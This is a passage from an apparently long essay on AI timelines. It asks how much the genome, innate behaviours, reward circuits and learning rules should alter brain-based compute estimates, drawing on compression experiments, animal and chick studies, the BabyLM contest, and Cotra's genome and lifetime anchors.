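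Barabási and Beynon then let a neuron's position determine its gene activity. In each layer, a gene is most active at one point and less active farther away, so three numbers describe its pattern there, two for the location of the peak and one for the width. With G genes and L layers, the network needs G × (G + 3L) parameters, however many neurons it has. For ten genes and three layers, that is 190 parameters. A two-stage network with more than 600,000 weights, compressed about 4,000-fold, classified over 80% of the digits correctly "at birth".

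Their spatial rules also transferred between digits and clothing, where the networks of Shuvaev and colleagues had failed. Barabási and Beynon kept the first set of weights fixed and retrained only the output. When moved from clothing to digits, ordinary networks stayed below 70% accuracy, while networks built from spatial rules reached 80% to 90%. Part of the advantage came from the spatial layout. Untrained spatial rules did worse than rules trained on the first task but still beat the ordinary networks.

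### How much the compression ratios prove

The two experiments show that a few rules can produce a network with useful abilities. They are weaker evidence about whether the human genome could do the same for a brain, because a compression ratio depends on how much larger the large network is than it needs to be.

The compression ratio depends on the size of the starting network. Barabási and Beynon's spatial rules reached 80% accuracy on digits with less than 2% of the parameters of the single-layer network, or about 157, and with 0.025% of the parameters of the larger network, or about 156. The rules were about the same size and worked equally well, but the compression was 50-fold in one case and 4,000-fold in the other. Similarly, the 322-fold compression in the table started from a network of 636,010 parameters, though a network of 7,840 can get 93% of the digits right. Relative to that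 smaller network, the compression is only about fourfold.

*Complex computation from developmental priors* (Barabási, Beynon and colleagues, 2023), the published version of the same research, compares the spatial rules with LeNet-5, a network that is already compact because it uses the same weights at many positions in an image. LeNet-5 reached 98.95% accuracy on digits with 61,706 parameters, while spatial rules with about half as many reached 96.7%. On the colour photographs, the rules did slightly better than LeNet-5 with the same number of parameters, 52.5% against 50.6%. These gains are modest compared with a factor of 4,000.

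The brain may also be larger than its tasks require, in which case 76,000-fold compression may be less demanding than it sounds. The highest compression ratio at which the game-playing networks still did well was about 3,500, roughly a twentieth of the brain's. But the two ratios are not directly comparable, because nobody knows how much redundancy the human brain has.

The models also get some information that an animal's genome would have to supply. Engineers chose the number of layers and their general design. Shuvaev and colleagues gave neurons labels that partly encoded their position in the image, and didn't count the labels as part of the small network. In a growing animal, chemical signals and cell divisions have to create such differences between cells.

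Neither method closely imitates evolution, because both use gradients, which show how to change each number to reduce the error. In the experiment by Shuvaev and colleagues, what the large network learns goes back into the small one, as though parents could write their experience into their children's DNA. Natural selection can only keep genomes that happened to do well. The experiments therefore show that compact solutions exist for certain tasks, but they don't measure how long evolution would take to find them.

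Two studies from 2026 extend this work. Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, built a network from copies of one module with 20 to 80 neurons. One of its tasks was to report whether the last n digits in a stream of zeros and ones contained an odd or even number of ones. They added another module each time n increased. With ordinary training, a link between two modules of 80 neurons has 6,400 weights to learn, and every new module adds another such link. When a small network generated the links instead, the number of trained parameters hardly grew as the task got harder.

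The generated links were similar across modules, with correlations of 0.67 to 0.90, compared with 0.05 to 0.14 under direct training. At the smaller module sizes, they also withstood random changes to the weights better. But both tasks in the study extend by repeating similar steps, so a short rule has a good chance of working. The method would save less on knowledge that doesn't repeat, such as a vocabulary.

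In *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, Midler and Vazquez (2026) report that simulated evolution can speed up learning itself, which compression didn't do in Shuvaev and colleagues' work. An inductive bias is a built-in tendency to learn some things more easily than others. The journal eLife's assessment called the study useful but its evidence incomplete, so the study doesn't settle whether people mainly inherit a head start or a faster way of learning.

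### A program with a library of parts

Hamidi and colleagues cite a 2025 article by Mitchell and Cheney that describes the genome as a generative model of the organism, which is more like a program than a blueprint. Each line in a blueprint corresponds to part of the building, whereas one instruction in a program can run many times and affect everything that comes after it. On Mitchell and Cheney's view, a small genetic change could enlarge the cortex by letting certain cells divide a few more times, without adding any instructions for the extra neurons.

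Very short programs can have long outputs. In a 2026 forum debate about the genome's size, one contributor gave the example of a theoretical computer with five internal states and two symbols. Its rules fit in less than six bytes, yet one version runs for 47,176,870 steps before it stops.

But nobody can choose a long output and expect to find a short program that produces it. There are only about 280 trillion six-byte programs, so they can produce at most that many outputs. A commenter on *mechanisms too simple for humans to design*, another forum discussion, compares DNA to the seed of a procedurally generated world, the short number from which a video game builds a landscape. Someone replied that this can't create useful design "from thin air". Anyone looking for a specific arrangement in Minecraft that takes 100 bits to describe should expect to try around 2^100 seeds.

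The first commenter also argues that a cell's machinery for reading DNA is more complex than the DNA. This is a fair point about organisms in general, since DNA does nothing without a cell and the laws of chemistry, but it explains little about the human brain in particular. Mice have very similar machinery, and the mother's genes encode the proteins in a human egg. Most of what makes a human brain different from a mouse brain must still be in the genome or come from the surroundings.

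The 2026 debate was mainly about animals' surroundings. Its opening post argued that evolution can use everything an animal reliably encounters the way a programmer uses a library of code written by someone else. A description can be much shorter when the reader already has most of the content. For example, a computer that stores the text of the Bible can be told to print it in a few words.

The author's example was the concept of a bear. If parents reliably show their children pictures of bears, every child will acquire the concept, though encoding a full description of a bear would take far more DNA than encoding an interest in pictures. The author accepted that people would normally call this learning but thought it could also count as compression, because the child could not have learned anything else. Another contributor thought that a brain grown from DNA would still be of little use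 without teaching, just as a language model with well-chosen starting weights would still need long training.

The need for experience matters more to the synapse anchor than the choice of words. The arrangement in the bear example saves space in the genome, but the child still has to see the pictures. A developer who copied this arrangement would still have to provide the training data.

The post's author also suggested that the genome might contain instructions to modify circuits that have already learned something, for example by copying a circuit from one region to another or joining parts of two circuits. A complicated ability could then take very few bits if most of its parts already existed, and it could also require less experience. Hamidi and colleagues do something similar in their model, training the first module and then copying its internal connections into every new one without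 further training. Their earlier work found that the links between modules could not be copied this way, so they had to train those separately. But a computer can copy a list of numbers exactly, and the contributors to the debate gave no evidence that a brain can transfer learned synapse strengths between regions.

A more modest claim is that the genome mostly controls what the brain learns and when. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone suggested that evolution may have put much of its complexity into loss functions, the formulas that score a network's mistakes during training. Language models mostly use a simple loss function, based on how well they predict the next word. Marblestone thinks the brain may use many that together act as a curriculum, with different ones for different regions and stages of development. He compares these loss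 functions to a large body of computer code.

Such code could easily fit into 64 megabytes, but its size would be a poor measure of how hard it was to find. Natural selection can find 100 useful bits without trying all 2^100 possibilities, because it can keep partial improvements and build on them. It still has to test them on living animals over many generations, and a developer who didn't know the code would need some other way to find it.

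## What animals and people are born with, and what they learn

The genome's size limits how much an animal can inherit. To find out what it does inherit, researchers test newborns or raise animals in conditions that rule out a particular kind of learning. They have found inherited structure of four kinds:

- Fixed behaviours, which an animal performs properly the first time.
- Ready-made detectors, which pick out something important, such as a face, from what the animal senses.
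- Drives and reward signals, which make some outcomes attractive and others unpleasant.
- Learning rules and large-scale layout, which determine how synapses change and which regions send signals to which.

### One case of each kind

Mice run from birds of prey without having to learn that the birds are dangerous. Yilmaz and Meister (2013), in *Rapid Innate Defensive Responses of Mice to Looming Visual Stimuli*, put laboratory mice in a box with a shelter and a screen overhead. When a dark disc on the screen grew quickly, as the outline of a diving bird would, the mice ran for the shelter or froze.

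Fixed behaviours can still change a little with experience. Winning fights makes a mouse more aggressive later, through a circuit in the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain. Such a circuit may need only one adjustable number, a running tally of wins, which is very different from learning a skill.

A detector finds something but doesn't determine how the animal responds to it. In *Newborns' preferential tracking of face-like stimuli and its subsequent decline* (1991), Johnson, Morton and colleagues slowly moved head-shaped boards past babies in their first hour of life. The babies turned their eyes and heads further to follow a board with facial features in the right places than one with the same features jumbled. The preference faded after about a month. A crude detector that keeps a baby looking at faces until slower learning takes over would produce this pattern.

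Some inborn biases are harder to explain. According to Scientific American's *‘Mind-blowing’ baby chick study challenges a theory of how humans evolved language*, chicks only hours old match particular sounds with particular shapes, as people pair "bouba" with a round shape and "kiki" with a spiky one.

Hunger makes food attractive but doesn't determine how an animal gets it. A hungry animal can draw on anything it has learned, such as where it found food last week. In *AGRP neurons are sufficient to orchestrate feeding behavior rapidly and without training*, Aponte, Atasoy and Sternson (2011) used light to switch on about 800 neurons in the hypothalamus of mice, and the mice began to eat voraciously within minutes. Social drives may work similarly. Asterisk describes a circuit in the mouse hypothalamus that makes isolation unpleasant and company more attractive afterwards.

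The visual cortex is already extensively organized before an animal has had much chance to learn. *A hierarchical, retinotopic proto-organization of the primate visual system at birth* (Arcaro and Livingstone, 2017) reports scans of infant macaques in which neighbouring parts of the retina already corresponded to neighbouring parts of the cortex, and the visual areas formed a hierarchy. This layout determines what information each area has to learn from, but it doesn't by itself let the animal recognize any particular object.

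### Byrnes's two subsystems

In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 2. “Learning from scratch” in the brain*, last revised in January 2026, Byrnes argues that most of the brain inherits only learning rules and layout, and that fixed behaviours, detectors and drives are mainly in the small remaining part. A region learns from scratch if its output is useless to the animal at first and becomes useful only through learning during the animal's lifetime. By this definition, a network that starts from random weights learns from scratch, and so does a blank flash drive.

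A brain region that learns from scratch can still inherit a lot. Byrnes says the cortex would count as learning from scratch even if it had 50,000 different learning algorithms in 50,000 places, though he doesn't think it does. The learning also doesn't have to be about the outside world. He imagines a bird whose brainstem can judge whether a song is good but has no instructions for singing one. The bird could find the right song by trial and error, and we would still reasonably call the song innate.

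Byrnes assigns these shares of the brain's volume:

| Regions | Share of volume | Learns from scratch? |
|---|---|---|
| Cortex (including the hippocampus) and striatum, a deeper structure that helps select actions | about 80% | yes |
| Cerebellum | about 10% | yes |
| Hypothalamus, brainstem and some smaller regions | under 10% | no |

*[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems* calls the regions that learn from scratch the learning subsystem and the rest the steering subsystem. It puts the learning subsystem at over 90% of the brain. An earlier version put it at 96% and also counted the thalamus and another deep structure, the pallidum, as part of it.

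The steering subsystem's share of the synapses is probably even smaller. Based on the neuron counts used to estimate the synapse total, everything outside the cortex and cerebellum adds only about 4% to that total, even at 10,000 synapses per neuron.

Some of Byrnes's evidence comes from newborns. If the cortex is useless at birth, other regions must control everything useful a newborn does. He cites a 2023 review by Blumberg and Adolph, who conclude that the cortex doesn't control a baby's eye, face, head and limb movements at birth, but gradually comes to do so over the first year and beyond.

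Evidence that babies are born with an ability is hard to interpret. Researchers have argued for decades over whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out their tongue, because newborns also stick out their tongues in response to flashing lights and bursts of music. A three-month-old baby has also had about four million waking seconds to learn, so an ability seen at that age may not be inborn.

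Another argument starts from the cortex's similar structure throughout, even though adults use different areas of it for sight, language and movement. One learning method that receives different inputs could explain both the similar structure and the different uses, just as engineers can train transformers on text, images or music. Experiments on ferrets support this. When Sur and colleagues redirected signals from newborn ferrets' eyes to the auditory cortex, which normally handles sound, that area developed cells that responded to lines at particular angles.

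Byrnes also points to wiring that seems random in its details. The cerebellum's granule cells combine incoming signals in many different ways. Some combinations happen to be useful, and downstream cells can learn to rely on those and ignore the rest. In fruit flies, the equivalent cells have different connections even in genetically identical animals. If the genome leaves the combinations to chance, it can't preset the downstream cells to use them.

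Byrnes says his confidence that these regions learn from scratch comes mostly from his own work. He has spent years trying to explain facts about the brain on that assumption, and he keeps finding explanations he considers good. That may be a sensible reason for him to continue, but it is weak evidence for anyone else because he is judging his own explanations.

### Objections from neuroscience

One commenter on the post asked why evolution would leave the cortex untrained if it could give the cortex a head start. Animals have seen edges for as long as they have had eyes, so inborn edge detectors ought to be useful. Neurons in the visual cortex respond to edges at particular angles even in animals whose eyelids researchers have sewn shut to prevent any visual experience.

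Byrnes asked whether this was true without retinal waves, the bursts of activity that spread across the retina before an animal can see. The commenter replied that blocking the waves disrupts the cortex about as badly as being born without eyes. Mutant mice with less orderly waves can't follow moving stripes properly. So the edge detectors are inborn in the sense that they develop without light, but the cortex may still learn them from the waves.

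The commenter also thought that learning everything from scratch would take too long in practice, and gave the example of convolutional networks, which engineers designed because fully connected networks were poor at recognizing images. A convolutional network detects small patterns by using the same weights across the whole image. Byrnes replied that this network also starts with random weights, so a system can be strongly biased towards certain patterns and still learn from scratch.

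His answer is correct, but it makes learning from scratch a weaker claim than it may sound. The commenter pointed out that the first step of a learning rule could, in principle, set every synapse to its adult value. Nobody thinks the brain works this way, but the example shows that random starting weights alone aren't enough to judge how much a brain inherits, because the learning rule and the layout can contain a great deal of inherited information.

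They agreed more about what a model would need. The commenter accepted that a program that learned from scratch could end up working much like a brain, though it might take longer without evolution's shortcuts. The commenter also doubted that whatever evolution had put into the cortex was strictly necessary.

One of Zador's examples of inborn behaviour is burrowing in two related species of mice. Oldfield mice dig a long entrance tunnel and an escape tunnel, while deer mice dig a short burrow with no escape tunnel. Mice of both species do this even in a laboratory where they have never seen a burrow. In *Discrete genetic modules are responsible for complex burrow evolution in Peromyscus mice*, Weber, Peterson and Hoekstra (2013) crossed the two species and traced the differences in their burrows to a few regions of the genome.

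Byrnes objects that Zador's article treats the brain as a single thing and doesn't consider that the cortex and brainstem might differ completely in how much they learn. An instinct for digging could depend on the brainstem while the cortex starts out untrained. To decide between the two views, researchers would have to show where in the brain particular inborn abilities are located, not just that animals have them.

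*Woods’ new preprint on object permanence*, a 2024 post by Byrnes, describes experiments in which surgeons removed rats' whole cortex. The rats still got around fairly well and could swim to a platform they could see. They sometimes got stuck in narrow passages, and as Byrnes recalls, they failed when the platform was hidden under water and they had to work out its position from distant landmarks. The deeper brain regions can evidently do a lot by themselves, at least in rats, but an intact rat may use its cortex for the same tasks.

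### Behaviour from a fly's wiring diagram

Wiring can also produce useful behaviour in an untrained simulation. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024), Shiu, Sterne and colleagues used a map of an adult fruit fly's brain connections to simulate more than 125,000 neurons and about 50 million synapses. Each neuron followed the same rule, adding up its incoming signals and firing if the total was high enough.

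When Shiu and colleagues activated the sugar-sensing neurons in a simulated fly brain, activity spread to the neurons that make a fly extend its mouthparts to feed. Activating touch-sensitive neurons on the antennae triggered a circuit for grooming the antennae. The researchers tested predictions from the simulation in living flies and confirmed many of them, even though the simulation left out most of the chemistry and the different shapes of real neurons.

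This is good evidence for Zador's general point that wiring can contain a behaviour. It doesn't show how much of the wiring is inherited, because the map came from an adult fly that already had some experience. Byrnes would place reflexes like feeding and grooming in the steering subsystem, and the fly has a separate learning centre, the mushroom body.

Other researchers have needed some training to fill in what a wiring map leaves out. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) trained a model of the fly's visual system to detect motion. They kept its connections fixed and adjusted only the unknown properties of its neurons and synapses. All cells of one type shared the same values, so they had fewer than 800 numbers to adjust. With so much of the layout inherited, this very small amount of learned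 information was enough for the model to reproduce many known responses of real neurons.

### Reward signals as evolution's main work

If most of the human brain learns from scratch, evolution still has to make sure it learns the right things. Marblestone suggested that evolution put much of its complexity into loss functions, and he explains in Asterisk why learning the right things takes many different signals. Rewarding only survival or reproduction would not work, because an animal would die or fail to mate before the signal could teach it anything. Instead, animals get rewards along the way for eating, keeping warm, playing and exploring.

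Different rewards can produce very different skills from similar learning machinery. Marblestone suggests that beavers may find it rewarding to pick up sticks, and that young squirrels pay special attention to acorns. Human babies attend to faces and voices, which helps them learn language and social skills. The steering subsystem needs its own senses to generate such rewards. In mammals it has the superior colliculus, a mostly inborn visual centre in the midbrain that detects motion, faces and threats.

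A small set of inborn signals can also start a chain of learning. Ullman, Harari and Dorfman (2012) proposed that infants inherit a detector for events in which one thing makes another move. The cause is often a hand, so infants can use the detector to learn to recognize hands, and the genome doesn't need to describe a hand in detail. People usually look at what their hands are doing, so an infant who can also find faces can then learn to tell where someone is looking.

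Rewards that depend on learned ideas are harder to explain. Someone may feel ashamed after making a mistake in front of a scientist they admire, but the genome can't specify in advance which neurons will come to represent that scientist. Byrnes proposes circuits called Thought Assessors, which learn to predict the steering subsystem's reactions from activity in the learning subsystem. If certain thoughts have regularly come before an inborn reaction such as fear, an assessor can learn to set off that reaction when a related thought occurs.

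A young songbird remembers an older bird's song and practises copying it thousands of times. Some of its dopamine neurons change their activity depending on whether a note came out closer to the remembered song or further from it. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress this error signal. The bird inherits the urge to copy and a way of judging its attempts, and it learns the song itself. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron that send signals to different parts of the mushroom body, so a brain can have more than one teaching signal.

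Marblestone's most direct evidence about which parts of the brain evolution shaped most comes from a 2023 paper in *Nature* by Fei Chen and colleagues. They found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This fits his argument, since a region full of specialized reward circuits would need many different cell types, while a general learning system could repeat the same few.

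However, the number of cell types is only an indirect measure of how complicated a region's inherited circuitry is, because a complicated circuit could also consist of a few kinds of cell in a precise arrangement. Those deep regions also regulate breathing, temperature and hormones, so they would need specialized cells even if they supplied no teaching signals. Marblestone himself describes Byrnes's theory as far from validated in its details.

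### Activity before the eyes open

Retinal waves make it difficult to say when learning begins, because they give a developing brain patterned activity before it receives any light. In *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026) tested how much organization a network could learn from these waves alone. They generated 160,000 images, or about four and a half hours of waves at ten images a second, using a simulator with settings based on recordings from chicks. They then trained transformers with 23 to 36 million parameters on the full set of images 100 times.

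The training used no labels. It made the networks' internal descriptions of two images more alike if the images appeared within 0.3 seconds of each other, and less alike otherwise. After training, the networks had three features of newborn visual systems that they had lacked before: their early layers distinguished lines at different angles, their later layers grouped objects by shape rather than colour, and each successive layer drew on a wider area of the image. None of these features developed when Pandey and colleagues scrambled the order of the images.

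They conclude that there is no need to give genes a central role in organizing the visual system. The experiment doesn't support so strong a conclusion. It shows that one general learning method can produce these features without instructions for each of them, but a chick still inherits the source of its training data, because its genes have to build the retina that makes the waves. Its genes also have to supply the learning rule, which the engineers provided in the experiment.

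Organized activity can appear even in brain tissue that has no eyes. In *Preconfigured neuronal firing sequences in human brain organoids*, van der Molen, Spaeth and colleagues (2025) recorded from brain organoids, small pieces of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells. The organoids had never received sensory input, yet groups of their neurons fired in repeated sequences, as did neurons in slices of cortex from newborn mice. Cells that researchers had separated and grown in a dish did not show these sequences. This suggests that the way the tissue grows produces some order before experience does. But a repeated sequence is not itself an ability, and nobody has shown that these particular sequences help an animal do anything.

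### Raising chicks and networks in the same surroundings

Comparing how an animal and a network learn is fairer if both see the same things. Justin Wood's laboratory at Indiana University makes this comparison with newly hatched chicks, which can walk on their first day and don't need a parent. The chicks hatch in darkness and move to chambers where the only objects are images on two screens. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Pandey, Lee and colleagues, 2024) uses the results from 35 chicks.

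For a week, each chick saw one object, which rotated back and forth through 60 degrees. Chicks imprint on such an object and try to stay near it as they would their mother. In the second week, one screen showed the familiar object from one of 12 ranges of angles, 11 of them new, and the other showed an unfamiliar object. The chicks spent more time near the familiar object, even when the unfamiliar one looked more like what they had seen in the first week.

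Lee (2021), in *Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, reported that convolutional networks could learn the same task. These networks have a built-in structure suited to images, so Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, repeated the comparison with vision transformers, which have less of this structure built in. They recreated the chamber in a video game engine and collected 80,000 images from a virtual animal moving through it. After training on these images, transformers of every size did at least as well as the chicks, though the smallest scored lower than the others. Convolutional networks trained with the same objective scored 7.3% higher than the transformers, so the built-in structure helped somewhat but wasn't necessary.

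The chicks and the networks also had roughly comparable amounts of data. If a chick's visual system learns from ten images a second and the chick sleeps half the time, it gets about 430,000 images a day, or three million in the training week. The networks had far fewer different images but went through them 100 times, for a total of eight million. This gap is much smaller than the one between people and language models.

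The test favoured the networks in one way. To get an answer from them, Pandey and colleagues added a final layer and trained it on labelled pictures of both objects, usually from 11 of the 12 ranges of angles. The chicks got no labels, and the unfamiliar object was new to them. The networks still performed about as well as the chicks when the final layer learned from only one range, and a version without any labels did better than chance. Unlike the networks, though, a chick inherits an urge to approach one particular object, which turns what it has learned into behaviour.

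Chicks and networks also seem to have trouble with similar tasks. In *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features*, chicks learned to recognize objects with solid surfaces but not line drawings of the same objects. *Common visual learning constraints in transformers and newborn brains* repeated this comparison with artificial networks, and transformers showed the same pattern. Shared failures are better evidence of similar learning than shared successes, because two very different methods can both solve an easy task.

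Later experiments examined which part of a chick's experience matters. *Computational origins of shape perception* (Pandey, Wood and Wood, 2025) reports that untrained transformers grouped objects by colour, but after training on a chick's view of a single object, they grouped new objects by shape. They did not do this when the virtual animal could look or move in only a few ways, so seeing one object from many angles seems surprisingly useful.

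But chicks do not adopt every pattern they see. Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024), in *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, studied whether chicks expect an object to keep existing behind a screen. Eight chicks spent four days in a world where nothing ever hid anything else. In the first test, their object moved behind one of two screens, and all eight stayed closer to that screen for at least the first 30 seconds.

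Next, four chicks grew up seeing the object go behind a screen and reappear there. Four others saw it thousands of times disappear behind one screen and reappear from behind the other. In the test, both groups went to the screen where the object had disappeared, and Wood and colleagues found no difference between them. A network that learned only to predict its surroundings would probably learn the second group's false rule, that an object hidden behind one screen turns up behind the other.

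The chicks still expected objects to persist after four days of contrary evidence. Their learning rule might be strongly biased towards objects that persist, or their brains might have acquired that bias from retinal waves. Byrnes has a hunch that the superior colliculus, or its equivalent in birds, might instead keep a map of where something worth approaching was last seen. Such a map would guide a chick to the right screen and would not change with training. The experiments can't distinguish these explanations, and each used only eight chicks, but the effect was large.

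### Learning language from a child's share of text

Researchers can't raise children in controlled chambers, so comparisons for language are less exact. The BabyLM contest, which began in 2023, limits language models' training text to about as many words as a child encounters. Its larger category allows 100 million words, roughly what a child would hear in 13 years at 20,000 words a day, and its smaller one allows 10 million. The texts include children's books and transcripts of speech to children.

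One of the tests uses pairs of sentences that differ in a small point of grammar, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". A model passes if it assigns the correct sentence a higher probability. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2023) report in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* that the winning models did better on the contest's tests than some models trained on trillions of words. Many teams tried to imitate child development by training on easier text first, but this mostly didn't help.

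The best entry in the second contest was trained both to predict the next word and to fill in missing words, according to *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (Hu, Mueller and colleagues, 2024). No entry that learned from pictures as well as text beat the organizers' own models, so adding pictures did not automatically make learning more efficient. Models trained with more computation generally scored higher.

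These results make it less likely that a learner has to inherit detailed rules of grammar, since a network without them can learn a good deal of grammar from about as many words as a child hears. They are weaker evidence about the rest of what a child learns, because the contest's tests cover little of what a 13-year-old can do, such as hold a conversation, plan a day or explain why something is funny. The models also start with written text, already divided into words, whereas a baby has to find the words in continuous speech.

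The early contests let developers train a model on the same text as many times as they liked, and some of the best entries reread it hundreds of times. In 2025, the organizers limited models to ten passes, or a billion words in the larger category. They also added a category in which a model can learn by interacting with another model, because children get replies when they speak.

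## Bringing inherited structure into the estimate

A newborn's reflexes, reward signals and learning rules all come from evolution, but they affect an AI forecast in different ways. Someone who objects that a synapse count ignores instincts could mean that the model will be too small, that it will need more training data than a person does, or that somebody has to find the right design before any training can work. Each of these problems needs its own correction to the forecast.

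### Size, data and design

Instincts give little reason to make the model bigger, because a count of the whole brain already includes the circuits behind them. A count of the neocortex alone leaves out the hypothalamus and brainstem, but including them would add no more than about 4%.

Training data is a more serious problem. The chicks that still expected hidden objects to stay put after four days of contrary evidence may have had a bias that an ordinary network would have to learn from examples. If people inherit many such biases, a network with as many parameters as a brain has synapses could still need far more experience than a person. That might explain part of the 400,000-fold gap between the reference model's training data and what someone could read in 32 years.

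People also inherit their learning rules, which may save even more data. A developer can make up for a network's missing knowledge with extra training, but somebody has to discover a better learning rule.

A synapse count doesn't measure how much search it took to find the brain's design. The brain's layout, learning rules and drives came from selection among animals over hundreds of millions of years, and nobody could work out from an adult brain how many variants failed. Similarly, if a developer trains 30 models and only the last one works, the developer pays for all 30, but the working model has no more parameters than if it had been the first.

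The three corrections also change total training compute by different amounts. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 10% more parameters takes 21% more compute to train, because it also needs 10% more data. Training the same model on 10% more data takes 10% more compute. A second full training run doubles the total.

### The genome anchor

Cotra's genome anchor brings evolution into the estimate by basing the model's parameter count on the size of the genome. Cotra reasoned that evolution searched through small genomes that code for large brains, a much smaller search than one through all possible large brains. Researchers might be able to take the same shortcut. The model would then have 7.5 × 10^8 parameters, one per byte of the genome, but would do as much computation as the model in her neural network anchor, 10^16 FLOP per subjective second.

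She allowed for the parameter count to be up to about a thousand times higher or lower, rather than trying to work out how much of the genome concerns the brain.

The horizon is long because evolution selected for learning ability over whole generations. Cotra used a range of one to 32 years, with a middle value of about five years, or 1.6 × 10^8 seconds. Her training formula then gives:

10^16 × 1.6 × 10^8 × 1,700 × (7.5 × 10^8)^0.8 ≈ 3 × 10^34 FLOP

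Her median over the whole range of values is 3 × 10^33, about 30,000 times less than her median for an ordinary network with a long horizon.

On one of Cotra's two readings of this anchor, researchers would actually design a model with so few parameters if they tried for two to five years. She was very sceptical of this. Such a model would do about 13 million FLOP per parameter in each subjective second, compared with about 30 in her neural network anchor. An ordinary network needs so many parameters partly because its designers don't have to know how the finished system will work. Removing more than 99.999% of them would be a large step towards writing the program by hand.

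She added that researchers would already be using such compact designs if they were easy to find, because they would save a lot of computation. To build one, researchers would have to learn how the genome directs brain growth or invent something equally good. Even then, ordinary training methods might not work on it. The compact networks of Shuvaev and colleagues worked, but only on small tasks.

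On the other reading, the model is an ordinary network, and the size of the genome only indicates how much of its training needs a long horizon. Cotra's formula gives 6.5 × 10^14 samples for 3 × 10^14 parameters, and about 2 × 10^10 samples for 7.5 × 10^8 parameters. If only about 2 × 10^10 samples had to be long, they would make up 0.003% of the total but use nearly all of the compute. At five years each, they would take about 3 × 10^34 FLOP, while the rest would take 2 × 10^32 at 32 seconds each.

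Cotra found this reading more convincing but still doubted it, because of a calculation about mice. A mouse's genome is about as long as a person's. If the genome determines how much training it takes to produce a good learner, then a learner with a brain somewhat smaller than a mouse's should be cheap. Her test case was again the model that learns an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person, with 10^11 FLOP per subjective second and samples of one hour, but this time with one sample per parameter:

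10^11 × 3,600 × 7.5 × 10^8 = 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP

At 10^17 FLOP per dollar, this costs $2.7 million, although Cotra's figure was $2.25 million. A few million dollars would not have deterred researchers, though the $200 million for an ordinary network might have. Researchers had tried to build models that learn new skills, but by 2020 none of these models could master a new game this quickly. Cotra counted that failure as substantial evidence against the genome anchor.

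This evidence is weaker than it looks, even leaving aside what later models can do. The $2.7 million estimate for the genome version assumes one sample per parameter, but the formula behind the $200 million estimate for the ordinary network calls for about 28 at this size. With 28 samples per parameter, the genome version costs about $77 million, which is not much cheaper than the ordinary network. The two models also aren't very different in size, since the ordinary network has 3 billion parameters and the genome version has 750 million. Most of the gap between the two estimates comes from their different assumptions about data.

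### One lifetime as one training run

Byrnes thought the genome anchor matched the wrong parts of biology and machine learning. In the follow-up to his 2020 comment, he listed his own matches beside those he thought Cotra was using. His version relies on hyperparameters, the settings engineers choose before training, such as the number of layers or the size of each correction.

| In biology | Byrnes's match | Cotra's match, as Byrnes understood it |
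|---|---|---|
| One lifetime of about a billion seconds | One full training run | One short run within training, such as one play of a video game |
| The genome | Hyperparameters and the learning algorithm | The trained parameters |
| An adult's synapses | The trained parameters | Possibly the model's temporary activity |
| Many lifetimes | Several training runs | One full training run |

His main argument was that a brain and a trained network get their information in the same way. A brain starts with a fairly small number of inherited settings, then adjusts a very large number of synapses over a lifetime. A network starts with a few hyperparameters and ends training with billions of adjusted parameters. In the version he attributed to Cotra, everything a person learns in a lifetime has to fit into a single run of a model whose parameters are already fixed.

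Byrnes considered whether a model could hold that much in its activations, the temporary numbers that pass between its units while it runs. He doubted it, because networks usually have more parameters than activations, whereas a brain has far more synapses than its genome has bytes.

He developed the comparison in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (artificial general intelligence). Engineers do evolution's job by writing the training code, so the comparison has no separate counterpart to evolution.

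If one lifetime corresponds to one training run, the cost of finding a design depends on how many full runs the engineers need. Byrnes guessed 10 to 100 but said he had no particular basis for the numbers. A company can't afford to train its largest model many times, so its engineers choose the settings from smaller experiments. He believed that OpenAI had trained the full-size GPT-3 only once. A year later, in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, he lowered the guess to as few as one or two full runs, plus many smaller studies. A run that goes wrong may still be useful, since engineers can sometimes repair a partly trained model.

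Someone asked how the analogy would change Cotra's dates, and Byrnes said he didn't know. Another reader replied that 10 to 100 runs would take only one or two orders of magnitude more computation than a single human lifetime. Judging by eye from Cotra's charts, this reader thought the chance of transformative AI would reach 50% by about 2035 rather than about 2050, if her other assumptions stayed the same.

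That reply assumes each run takes only as much computation as a human lifetime, about 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 500 times as much. Byrnes argues that more computation isn't enough because today's networks use a different learning algorithm from the brain's. That may be true, but it makes the short timeline hard to test, since any disappointing result could mean that nobody has found the right algorithm yet. With existing algorithms, 10 to 100 full runs would take 10 to 100 times the computation in the reference estimate, rather than the computation of 10 to 100 human lifetimes.

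### The lifetime anchor

Cotra based her lifetime anchor on a brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s for 10^9 seconds, or 32 years:

10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 FLOP

This was only ten times the compute DeepMind had used to train AlphaStar. The reference model would need a similar amount if it could learn everything from one lifetime of reading. Its training would take 3 × 10^24 FLOP, at six FLOP per parameter for each of 5 × 10^9 tokens.

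She thought a developer would need more than that and raised the estimate by about three orders of magnitude, partly because babies may be born with what she called "baked-in priors" that speed up learning. These might include some idea of what faces look like, how languages work, how objects move or where one object ends and another begins. She thought giving a model the same priors might take extra computation, even if researchers could do it easily. They might need trial and error to build the priors in, or the model might have to learn more at the start. That extra learning would be a fixed amount, so it would matter less in a long training run.

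Cotra's other reasons had little to do with instincts:

- Existing models already needed far more data than a person gets in one lifetime, about 100 times as much in GPT-3's case.
- A larger, less efficient model costs more to run for each second of training and also needs more seconds.
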